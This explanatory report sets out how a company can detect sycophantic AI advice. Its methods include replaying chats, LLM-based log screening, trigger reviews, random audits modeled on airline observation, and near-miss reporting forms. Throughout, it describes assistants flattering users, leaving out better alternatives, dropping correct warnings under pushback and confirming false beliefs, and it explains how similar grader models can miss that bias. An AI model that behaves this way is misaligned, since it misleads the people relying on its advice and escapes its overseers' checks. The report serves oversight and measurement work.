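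For omitted alternatives, the reviewer counts how many replies mention overflow space. If 22 of 30 replies to the neutral version mention it but only 7 of 30 do when the director favors the lease, her opinion is making the assistant leave it out. If hardly any replies to either version mention it, the problem is different, and the reviewer should add overflow space to the question and see whether the assistant then prefers it. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) recommends testing separately whether an assistant mentions a good option and whether it prefers that option once it is mentioned, because the assistant can fail at either step. It found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes preferred an alternative to their own first recommendation when shown both.

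To test for anchoring, the company can put different growth forecasts in the question, say 5 percent in half the runs and 15 percent in the others, and compare the assistant's own estimates.

Testing the effect of pushback requires a slightly different setup. The company keeps the transcript up to the assistant's warning about the ten quiet months and adds the director's objection. In the comparison runs, it leaves out the objection and asks for the recommendation again, because some models change their answers when asked twice. The company should try objections that state an opposing view as well as objections that only express doubt. Huang and Zhang found that models' rankings under these two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. An opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures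 were 13 and 22.

A changed answer after pushback can also be a correction. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when pressured, and most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing new work. When users stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. The reviewer should therefore check whether the assistant gives a new reason when it withdraws a warning.

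Another set of runs should include an objection backed by real evidence, such as a signed contract that would fill the building all year. Otherwise an assistant that never changes its mind would get a perfect score. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21 percent versus 78 percent). But Opus 5 accepted only 27 percent of suggestions from apparently trustworthy sources, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5, and resisted some that would have corrected its mistakes. For the same reason, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) score resistance to pressure and response to evidence under separate rules in *FIGS*.

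### Retired models, long memories and single replies

A replay is possible only while the model is available. Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail, according to the company's *Model deprecations* page, where Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI also stops accepting requests through its standard interface once it shuts a model down. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 will shut down on December 11, 2026, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but it acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that retirement limits research.

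The company plans to check how the lease turned out a year after the building opens, but the model may have been retired by then. Replaying the question on its successor would test only the successor. For its largest decisions, the company should run the replay within a few weeks of the chat, or at the latest when it receives notice that the model will be retired. Replaying early also means that the people scoring the replies won't know how the decision turned out.

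Memory can be the main cause of the bias, so a replay without it could miss the problem. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated earlier chats in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's mistaken one 5.7 percent of the time when it had the full earlier chat, and 41.2 percent of the time when it had short notes stored by one commercial memory system instead. The notes tended to keep the user's misconception and lose the context that corrected it. The company should run its question with and without the note about the director's proposal, using a copy of the memory from the day of the chat.

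Long conversations are harder to repeat because if the assistant's first reply is different, the director's second message may no longer make sense. The company can keep the transcript fixed and regenerate only the last reply, but it would miss any bias that built up earlier. Pulipaka and colleagues instead have another model play the user, following a plan and reacting to each reply over ten turns. This lets the conversation develop naturally, but the simulated user may not push back as the director did.

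Even a perfect replay measures only the assistant's tendency to follow the user's opinion. The assistant favored the lease in four of the 30 neutral runs, so the director might have received the same recommendation without stating her opinion. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how often that happens, but they couldn't show whether it happened to her. A reviewer's finding about her case should be that the assistant was much more likely to approve the lease because she favored it.

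## Finding biased advice in conversation logs and ordinary decisions

A replay can confirm a suspicion about a reply, but someone has to suspect the reply first. The director liked the reply she got and has no reason to mention it, so the company must search for cases like hers. Software can screen every stored conversation. People can review the conversations and decisions that show a warning sign chosen in advance, which hospitals call a trigger. They can also review a random sample of ordinary decisions, as airlines do with ordinary flights.

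### Screening every conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, screened about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for three kinds of influence:

- Reality distortion, where the chatbot may leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that colleagues are plotting against them.
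- Value judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion, where the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

A transcript seldom shows what someone later believed or did, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as requests for code, and kept 110,233, or about 7 percent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each scale. To protect privacy, no researcher read the conversations. Software grouped similar ones and summarized each group.

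Severe cases were rare. Anthropic reports rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild cases were far more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. When the chatbot distorted reality, it usually endorsed what the user already believed and seldom invented anything.

The director's conversation would probably not be rated severe, a rating meant for things like confirming a delusion. Flattery and small unchallenged errors are mild, and biased information is moderate. Under the grader's instructions, a financial decision above $10,000 is high-stakes, so a single lapse can be enough for a moderate rating. But failing to challenge something counts as less serious than actively endorsing it, and the assistant's main fault was not mentioning overflow space. Haiku might even have discarded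 the chat at the start, because reviewing a warehouse plan looks like routine work. The study's severe rates are therefore weak evidence of how often business advice is subtly biased.

To check the grader, a person rated 50 conversations on seven scales (the three kinds of distortion and four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability). Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and came within one level 96 percent of the time. The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a grader that always answered "moderate" would be within one level of every rating except "none."

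Fifty conversations are also too few to confirm rates as low as 1 in 1,300. If Opus wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, these mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe reality distortion it reported. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12 percent of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for distortion. That figure covers only cases Opus flagged, so it excludes any bias that both models missed.

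### Why user ratings are a poor guide

A company that saves effort by reading only the chats its staff rated badly could miss biased advice. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations in which someone had pressed Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three scales.

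The pattern reversed for value judgments and actions when the conversation contained signs that the distortion had happened. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me." Approval of these conversations was below average. This is partly a result of the method, because the grader counted regret as one of these signs, and someone who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

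Reality distortion was the exception. People who had adopted a false belief, and seemed to have acted on it, still rated their conversations more favorably than average. Most of them went on believing it, so they saw nothing to complain about. The director is in the same position if she signs the lease and still thinks the plan was sound. The company might find a manager who regrets a harsh email the assistant wrote through bad ratings, but it probably wouldn't find the director that way.

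Ratings are also unreliable for tracking trends. The share of troubling conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. The chatbot's behavior or its users may have changed. People may also have had fewer basic mistakes to complain about as models improved, which would make troubling chats a larger share of the feedback.

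### How many flags are false alarms

A screener's usefulness depends heavily on how common the fault is. Take an invented screener with a sensitivity of 80 percent, which means that it flags 80 percent of biased conversations. Its specificity is 90 percent, so it correctly leaves 90 percent of unbiased conversations alone and wrongly flags the other 10 percent. The share of its flags that are right is:

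sensitivity × rate ÷ [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

The company runs it on 10,000 conversations, and the table shows the result at two rates of bias. The first, 9 percent, is the share of personal-guidance conversations in which Anthropic found sycophantic behavior, as Willison (2026) quotes it. The second, 1 in 1,300, is the rate of severe reality distortion.

| | 9 percent are biased | 1 in 1,300 is biased |
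|---|---|---|
| Biased conversations | 900 | about 8 |
| Biased and flagged | 720 | about 6 |
| Biased and missed | 180 | about 2 |
| Unbiased but flagged | 910 | about 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 44 percent | 0.6 percent |

At the higher rate, a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation has almost an even chance of finding a real case. At the lower rate, the reviewer would read more than 160 conversations to find one. If each takes 20 minutes, that is over 50 hours, and most people would stop taking the flags seriously long before then.

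Raising the sensitivity would hardly help with the rare fault, because even a screener that caught all eight cases would still raise about 999 false alarms. If the fault occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, half the flags would be right only if the screener wrongly flagged no more than about 6 in 10,000 unbiased conversations, down from 1,000 now. The company would do better to screen for common, moderate bias than for rare disasters.

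Even when many individual flags are wrong, their total can help the company estimate how common the fault is:

rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With 1,630 flags in 10,000 conversations, this gives (0.163 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 9 percent. The estimate depends on how accurately the company knows its screener's error rates. If the false-alarm rate is 12 percent rather than 10, the estimate falls to about 6 percent.

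A second check on the flagged conversations would remove many false alarms. If an independent grader with the same accuracy reviewed the 1,630 flags, it would keep 576 real cases and 91 false ones, so 86 percent of the remaining flags would be right. Asking the same model again would remove far fewer false alarms, because it would repeat many of its mistakes.

### Reviews that start from a trigger

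Some harm in hospitals has long gone unreported, and many hospitals now look for clues in patients' records, such as an order to stop a drug suddenly, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. None of these proves that anything went wrong, but an antidote suggests that the patient may have had too much of a drug, which makes the record worth a closer look.

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared this method with two others at three large American hospitals. The study used 795 randomly chosen records of adults who had stayed more than a day in October 2004. Trained reviewers looked for triggers in each record and investigated any they found, and physicians made the final judgment. An event counted if medical care had contributed to an unintended injury that needed further monitoring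 or treatment, or that caused death.

The trigger reviews found 354 such events, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. All three hospitals had well-established safety programs, so simple neglect probably does not explain the low number of reports.

At one hospital, a local team also did a much fuller review of each patient's entire file. Judged against that review, the trigger method raised no false alarms and identified 95 percent of the patients who had suffered an event, while voluntary reports identified none of them.

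The comparison has weaknesses. Classen and colleagues all had ties to the institute that developed the trigger tool, which also paid for part of the study. The reviewers could find only what someone had written in a record, and the researchers did not assess whether the injuries were preventable. Still, a later review had a similar result. According to the *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, Hibbert and colleagues found that voluntary reporting picks up about 4 percent of the events that trigger reviews do.

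Other triggers flag possible missed diagnoses, which resemble bad advice more than a drug overdose does. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes programs that search all of a hospital's electronic records for signs such as an unexpected return visit. The return-visit trigger would have flagged the invented patient with the torn artery, but the review procedure would also have to include opening any AI conversation about the patient.

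These triggers raise many false alarms. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, experts found a missed opportunity for diagnosis in 39 of the 82 records flagged by a dizziness trigger and 31 of the 104 flagged by an abdominal pain trigger. Using machine learning to sort the flagged records raised the share of correct flags from 48 to 92 percent for dizziness and from 30 to 93 percent for abdominal pain, but it also discarded eight of the 70 real cases.

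A company could set up similar triggers for AI advice. These are some candidates:

| Trigger | Where to look | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reverses its advice after the user objects | Conversation log | The objection contained new facts |
| The user asks the same question in several chats and acts on the most favorable answer | Conversation log | The earlier questions were unclear |
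| The user defers completely, as in "you know better than me" | Conversation log | Politeness |
| Confidence rises by 20 points or more after a reply with no objections | Decision record | The evidence was strong |
| Someone undoes the decision within six months | Contracts, budgets and staffing records | Circumstances changed |
| The result misses the forecast by more than a quarter | Decision record, on the date set for checking | Bad luck |

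The director's lease shows why the company needs several triggers. A five-year lease is hard to undo in six months, so the reversal trigger would miss it. The forecast trigger would catch it if the building stood half empty, but not if a competitor's customers happened to fill the space. Her confidence rose from 70 to 90 percent after a reply that found no fault with the plan, and that rise would send her decision to a reviewer within days, whatever happened to the building later.

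Deference is on the list because Sharma and colleagues found more potential for distortion in conversations where users treated Claude as an authority. The other triggers are guesses, and the company should test each one. It could read the first 50 cases a trigger selects and replay the doubtful ones. If 15 of the 50 are biased, the trigger is about as accurate as the hospital trigger for abdominal pain. If only two are, the company should narrow the trigger or drop it.

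Triggers can also make automated screening more useful. If 30 percent of the conversations a trigger selects contain biased advice, the hypothetical screener's flags on them would be correct 77 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent when it screens every conversation.

The main weakness of triggers is that they find only the kinds of failure someone anticipated. Mahajan, Singh and colleagues acknowledge in *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* that their method identifies "a narrow spectrum of diagnostic errors." If the assistant leaves out an alternative and the user calmly accepts its advice, with no jump in confidence and no bad result, none of the triggers in the table will go off.

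### Watching ordinary flights

To find cases that leave no sign, people have to examine decisions that look normal. Airlines began examining normal flights in the 1990s. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its pilots used what they had learned on a three-day teamwork course. Delta could not learn this from check flights, because pilots fly by the book when someone is grading them. So in 1994 Delta and researchers at the University of Texas began putting observers in the spare cockpit seat on scheduled flights, a method that became known as the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA).

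Observing flights works only if crews behave as they normally would. Klinect, Murray and colleagues describe protections that make this more likely in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*. Observers record no names, flight numbers or dates. Any crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations to discipline a pilot, and the data goes to someone both sides trust. After more than 2,200 observed flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over what an observer saw.

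By 2006, observers had recorded thousands of flights. Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, report that crews made at least one error on about 80 percent of flights and averaged about three errors per flight. Crews did not notice, or did not act on, about 45 percent of these errors. Because a pilot may notice a small slip and reasonably let it pass, the share that crews failed to notice could be lower.

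About a quarter of the errors led to another error or to a state that reduced the flight's safety margin, such as a wrong altitude. The other three quarters had no such effect, so crews had little reason to report them. Crews also had a reason not to report deliberate departures from procedure. According to a later figure from Klinect, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, observers saw at least one such departure on 49 percent of flights. Many were minor, such as running through a checklist from memory.

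Observing normal work also helps an airline find the cause of errors. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) gives the example of a standard announcement that pilots must make during landing. If 5 percent of crews get it wrong, those crews may need help, but if 50 percent do, the procedure is probably at fault. Likewise, if one manager in 20 receives a one-sided review from the company's assistant, the reviewer should look at how that manager asked for it. If half of them do, the company should look at the model or the system prompt.

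### Sampling 400 decisions

To apply the method to AI advice, the company randomly samples decisions in which someone consulted the assistant, whether or not anything went wrong. The log already shows what the assistant wrote, so the company doesn't need an observer in the room. A reviewer reads the plan and the evidence and lists the main arguments and alternatives before opening the assistant's reply. A reviewer who read "the plan is sound" first might find it as convincing as the director did.

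LOSA observers compare what a crew does with the airline's written procedures. Before the analysis, a panel removes mistakes from the data, such as an "error" recorded for skipping an announcement that no procedure requires. A review of a warehouse plan has no such standard, so two reviewers could easily disagree about whether a reply was balanced. The company can write a short standard requiring, for example, that a review of any plan above $100,000 name the best alternative, give the strongest argument against the plan and state what information is missing. The director's reply would fail the first two requirements, and a reviewer could establish that in a few minutes.

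If 36 of 400 sampled decisions involved biased advice, the estimated rate is 9 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.028

The true rate is therefore probably between about 6 and 12 percent. A sample of 100 would double the margin to nearly 6 points. The FAA advises airlines to observe at least 50 flights for each type of aircraft, but 50 decisions would leave a margin of about 8 points here, too wide to show whether the problem is trivial or serious. The margin accounts only for random sampling error. If the reviewers overlook a third of the biased replies, a larger sample will narrow the margin but won't correct the estimate.

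Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If 1 conversation in 1,300 is severely distorted, a sample of 400 has a 74 percent chance of containing none. Finding no cases would show only that the rate is probably below about 0.75 percent.

A company that wants to know about its current model should review all 400 decisions within a few weeks. The work can also be spread over time. For *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014) reviewed 20 randomly chosen patient records every month for four years. At that pace, the company would need 20 months to review its 400 decisions. Its assistant might change several times in that period, and the result would then be an average across different models.

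LOSA takes a lot of time and work. Observers train for five days, then often spend three or four hours writing up each flight, and a full audit takes six to 12 months. The FAA recommends repeating it every three years to find out whether changes have worked. Continental Airlines audited its flights in 1996 and retrained its pilots. In 2000, it found 70 percent fewer landing approaches that broke its rules. The drop is encouraging, though other changes at the airline during those four years may have contributed to it.

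The protections for pilots would need some adapting, because removing names from a conversation often won't hide who wrote it. The company can choose reviewers from other departments and publish only totals. If staff don't trust these protections, some will ask a chatbot on their own phones instead, just as distrustful pilots change their behavior for the observer.

### What each method costs and misses

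The table compares the methods on the same 10,000 conversations, of which 900 are biased. It assumes that a reviewer needs 20 minutes for a flagged conversation and 30 for a sampled one, and that triggers select 300 conversations, 30 percent of which are biased. All these figures are invented to show how much the methods' results can differ.

| Method | Coverage | Reading time | Biased cases found | Most likely to miss |
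|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | All 10,000 conversations | About 540 hours | 720 | Bias that the grader shares |
| Triggers | 300 conversations that show a chosen sign | 100 hours | 90 | Bias that leaves no sign |
| Random sample | 400 conversations of any kind | 200 hours | About 36 | Rare, severe cases |

Screening finds the most cases but takes the most reading. Triggers take about 67 minutes per case, while the random sample takes more than five hours. But the company can't estimate the overall rate from triggers, because they are designed to select unusual cases. The random sample finds few cases, but it is the only method here that lets the company measure the rate without first knowing how accurate a screener is.

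Using more than one method also makes sense because, as *Predictive values of trigger tools for identifying adverse events in hospitalized patients* notes, one method may miss an event that another identifies. A company starting from nothing should probably take the random sample first. If the sample shows that 9 percent of advice is biased, screening is worth the reading time. If it shows no cases, most of a screener's flags would be false alarms, and reviewers' time would be better spent on a few triggers.

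Automated screening can miss biased advice in ways its accuracy figures may not show, because the grader is usually a language model too and may have the same weakness as the adviser. Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to grade conversations that people had with other Claude models. If a model tends to accept an enthusiastic plan when giving advice, a related model may accept the same plan when grading and rate "the plan is sound" as a fair summary. Using a grader from another developer may reduce this problem but is unlikely to remove it, because many developers train their models on human approval.

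A good average score doesn't rule this out. Say that four fifths of the biased replies contain obvious flattery and the rest only leave something out. A grader that catches 95 percent of the flattery and 20 percent of the omissions has an overall sensitivity of:

0.8 × 95 percent + 0.2 × 20 percent = 80 percent

That is the same 80 percent as before, but the grader would miss four out of five replies like the director's.

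The company can test for this by taking conversations that replays have already shown to be biased, adding them to the log, and counting how many the grader catches for each form of bias. It can also give the grader more information, since detectors that see only the reply perform poorly. For example, the grader could read the raw figures behind a plan and list the alternatives before it sees the assistant's answer.

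Reviewers should also read some of the conversations that the grader did not flag. If the invented screener performs as expected, it leaves 8,370 conversations unflagged, of which 180 are biased. A random sample of 200 should contain about four of them. If reviewers find 12 instead, the screener has probably missed about 500 cases, which would put its sensitivity near 60 percent rather than the expected 80 percent.

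Human reviewers can also miss what the assistant missed. If nobody on the review team knows that the company could rent overflow space for ten weeks a year, they won't notice that the reply left out this option, so at least one reviewer should know the business well. Even an expert can't review a conversation held on someone's own phone, or know that a manager nearly followed bad advice but decided against it. The company depends on the person who received the advice to report those cases.

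## Collecting near-miss reports from people who took the advice

For fifty years, pilots, controllers, mechanics and others in American aviation have reported mistakes and close calls to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). An organization can copy much of this system for AI advice, but people use ASRS when they know that something went wrong, and the operations director doesn't know that anything did.

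NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the system to a crash on December 1, 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

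### From a report to a warning

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and by April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. February 2026 was a quieter month, with 8,846. Pilots filed 69 percent of those and flight attendants 15 percent, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers together filed 9 percent. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. The reporter describes the event online or on paper, and puts their name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
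2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and look for hazards that need a quick warning. They combine reports about the same event.
3. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
4. Staff remove anything that could identify the people involved and return the strip to the reporter as proof of filing.
5. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organization that can do something about it.
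6. Analysts code selected reports by type and add them to a public database. NASA then destroys the originals.

NASA also prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter, so a pilot can learn from a stranger's mistake.

ASRS has issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. It can't order anyone to act on them, so any change depends on the recipient's cooperation. In a typical case, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

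The FAA regulates pilots and can punish them, so it decided that people would report more freely to another agency, NASA. NASA doesn't let ASRS analysts hold ongoing jobs with the FAA or the airlines. The distribution company needs a similar separation. Reports about the assistant shouldn't go to the director's boss or to the department that chose the assistant, which may not want to hear that it chose badly. A small review team elsewhere in the company or an outside firm could receive them.

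### What reporters are protected from

People sometimes describe ASRS as offering immunity, but the protection is narrower than that. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule. It waives the fine or license suspension only if all of these are true:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal that the person lacked the competence to fly;
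- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached. The FAA won't use any other report as evidence against the people in it, but it can act on the same event if it learns of it from another source.

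A company could make a similar promise not to discipline anyone on the basis of a report about AI advice, though it could still act on deliberate misconduct it discovered another way. The deadline would need to change, because the director might not learn about overflow space until a year after she signed. Any time limit should start when she learns something new, not when she reads the reply.

### What a pilot knows and the director doesn't

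According to the FAA, people can report a situation "in which they believe aviation safety was compromised." A pilot who flies past an assigned altitude has an altimeter that shows the error, and a copilot and usually a controller who may point it out. The observers on ordinary flights found that crews still overlook many small errors, and nobody reports those. People usually overlook the fault in biased advice, as most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment did.

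Asking people to report advice they were unhappy with would probably make matters worse. In Naveed and Fain's study of policy discussions, people rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The candid version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Despite instructions to remain respectful, it scored 3.66 for respect, while the most agreeable version scored 4.47. A form for unhappy users would therefore bring in more complaints about the candid chatbot, and a company that responded to them would end up with a more agreeable one.

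Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test with a simulated user, and the people who rated the chatbots were discussing questions with no correct answer, so the study does not show that people prefer wrong answers. The candid version may also have sounded colder, and the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of disagreement. But the agreeable versions scored no higher than the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that ordinary chatbots are already agreeable enough to please most people. In one test where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, the ordinary chatbot matched it 72 percent of the time.

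Asking people whether the advice seemed biased would not help much either. When Cheng and colleagues invited people to comment on their conversations, 7 percent of those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8 percent of those who had talked to the less agreeable one, a difference that could easily be chance.

### How some users do notice

Some people do catch a chatbot agreeing too readily, and their methods are a good starting point for a report form. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. They found four main ways in which users had noticed:

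- The chatbot used stock praise, such as calling every question "fantastic."
- It approved of something the user already knew to be poor. One person building a startup fed it weak business ideas on purpose, and it supported them all.
- Another chatbot, a search engine or a book gave a more critical answer.
- It contradicted itself when the user asked again or worded the question differently.

Praise is the easiest of these to spot and probably the least useful. Flattery was the weakest predictor of changed choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, so a form that relied on praise would mostly collect reports of replies that were irritating rather than damaging.

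In the other three cases, the user had something to compare the reply with. A person who asks once about an unfamiliar subject and acts on the answer doesn't, so the company can't expect them to detect bias. But it can ask whether they later found something to compare the answer with.

The study can't show how many users notice the behavior, because Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to flattery and agreement and so mostly found people who already had the problem in mind. Opinion was divided even among these people, partly because some users in distress valued the reassurance. By a rough count of emotional words, about 10 percent of the discussions were positive about the behavior and 9 percent were negative.

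### A form that asks what happened

The form should therefore list events that a person can observe without judging the advice. Each one gives a reviewer something to check.

| Event | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|
| The AI changed its answer when I objected | Whether the objection contained new facts, and whether the AI also gives way to an empty one |
| A colleague raised a point the AI had left out | Whether the AI had the information, and whether it mentions the point when the user states no preference |
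| I asked again, or asked another AI, and got a different recommendation | Whether the difference persists over 30 runs |
| The AI approved something I knew was weak | Whether it also approves when someone else is the author |
| I later found a cheaper or safer option that the AI had not mentioned | Whether that option was available on the day of the chat |

The form has no box for "the AI was biased," because most people would leave it empty and someone would eventually count the empty boxes as evidence that the AI was unbiased. It also has no satisfaction score.

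Suppose that three weeks after the director signs, someone in finance asks her why the company didn't just rent extra space for the autumn. Her form might look like this:

| Question | The director's answer |
|---|---|
| What were you deciding? | Whether to lease a second warehouse |
| What did you favor before you asked the AI? | Signing the lease |
| Did you tell the AI that? | Yes |
| What happened? | A colleague raised a point the AI had left out |
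| What was the point? | The crowding lasts ten weeks a year, and we could have rented overflow space for those weeks |
| When did you hear it? | Three weeks after signing |
| Did the AI have the information it needed? | Not sure. I attached the plan |
| Can you still change the decision? | Not without paying to leave the lease |
| Where is the conversation? | In the decision record |

She can fill this in while believing the assistant did a good job. She may even add that overflow space would have been a nuisance. The review team can replay her question and count how often the assistant mentions overflow space when she hasn't said what she wants.

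If finance had asked in time for her to rent overflow space instead, only two answers on the form would change. Without the form, nobody would record such a near miss, because it would look like ordinary teamwork in which finance questioned a plan and the plan improved. The assistant's part in it would be lost, along with a warning about the next plan that finance doesn't happen to read.

The person in finance should be able to file a report too. ASRS accepts reports from anyone who sees a problem, and a colleague who hasn't read the assistant's reassuring reply may be better able to notice this one.

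### How many reports to expect

The events on the form are common in good decisions as well, so most reports will turn out to be harmless. Say that people at the company consult the assistant on 500 recorded decisions a year and that its advice is biased in 9 percent of them, or 45. A colleague later raises a missing point in 40 percent of the biased cases and 10 percent of the others. The share of these events that involve biased advice is then:

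(45 × 0.4) ÷ (45 × 0.4 + 455 × 0.1) = 18 ÷ 63.5 ≈ 28 percent

That is three times the share in a random sample. But if only one person in five files a report, the team will get about 13 a year, of which perhaps four will be real cases. The director may not connect a remark in a meeting with a chat she had a month earlier, so the team probably can't rely on her to volunteer a report. The company could send her the form two weeks after the decision and again on the date set for checking the result. If four in five people then answered, the team would get about 51 reports a year, including 14 real cases. Reading them would take 17 hours, at 20 minutes each.

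These figures are invented. The company shouldn't use its own count of reports to track how often the assistant goes wrong. If reports double, the assistant may have become worse, or a popular manager may have told everyone to use the form. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* likewise warns that people often mistake the number of ASRS reports on a subject for a valid statistic. To measure the assistant's error rate, the company still needs the random sample of ordinary decisions.

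### What people catch that monitors miss

The best evidence that the form is worth having, even for a company that also screens logs and samples decisions, comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents in the company's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. People reported 38.3 percent of them, and automated monitors caught the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 percent.

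Reports from people were also more reliable than the monitors' alerts. About 6.6 percent were false alarms, compared with 11.0 percent of the alerts. They took longer to resolve, though, and 14.3 percent had to move from one team to another, partly because a person's complaint doesn't come with the diagnostic data that a monitor attaches. This is a good reason to put a link to the conversation on the form.

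Few of these incidents resembled biased advice. Among the serious ones that the researchers studied closely, half involved slow or failing services, about a third involved failed deployments, and 10.7 percent involved poor-quality answers. Chen and colleagues say that users were often the ones who found invalid output, since the software had run normally and returned a reply. But "people" in the 38.3 percent includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers. Nearly half of the services were also still in development or preview, when monitoring tends to be thin, so the share may have fallen since.

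Anthropic has had similar experiences more recently. Willison (2025) quotes its September 2025 explanation that three bugs had made Claude's answers worse and that its evaluations had not picked up the decline users were reporting. In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, its coding tool, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic traced the problems to three separate changes. According to InfoQ (2026), neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool had caught any of them. In both cases, users could see that the answers had become worse. Someone whose assistant gradually becomes more agreeable is more likely to think it has improved, so these examples support a form about events more than a complaints box.

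### Sharing reports outside the company

After one of its planes narrowly missed the mountain in 1974, the airline told only its own pilots. The distribution company would be making the same mistake if it fixed its system prompt and told no one else while thousands of other companies used the same model. In a European poll about faulty products, 81 percent of people who had a problem told the shop or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. The director will likewise tell her employer, if anyone, and the developer will hear about the problem only if her employer passes the report on.

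That poll appears in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting systems in nine American industries and identifies seven choices that anyone designing one has to make. The table applies these choices to ASRS and to a possible scheme for reporting biased advice.

| Choice | Options | ASRS | Biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
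| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, third parties; companies or government | Anyone in aviation, to NASA | Users to their employer, which reports to an independent body and the developer |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety, read broadly enough to include financial loss |
| How far the risk went | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | All four |
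| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Identity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Alerts to developers and a public database |

A reporting system's goal largely determines the rest of its design. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both learning and accountability, because people stop volunteering their mistakes to anyone who might fine them. A country that wants both probably needs a separate system for each.

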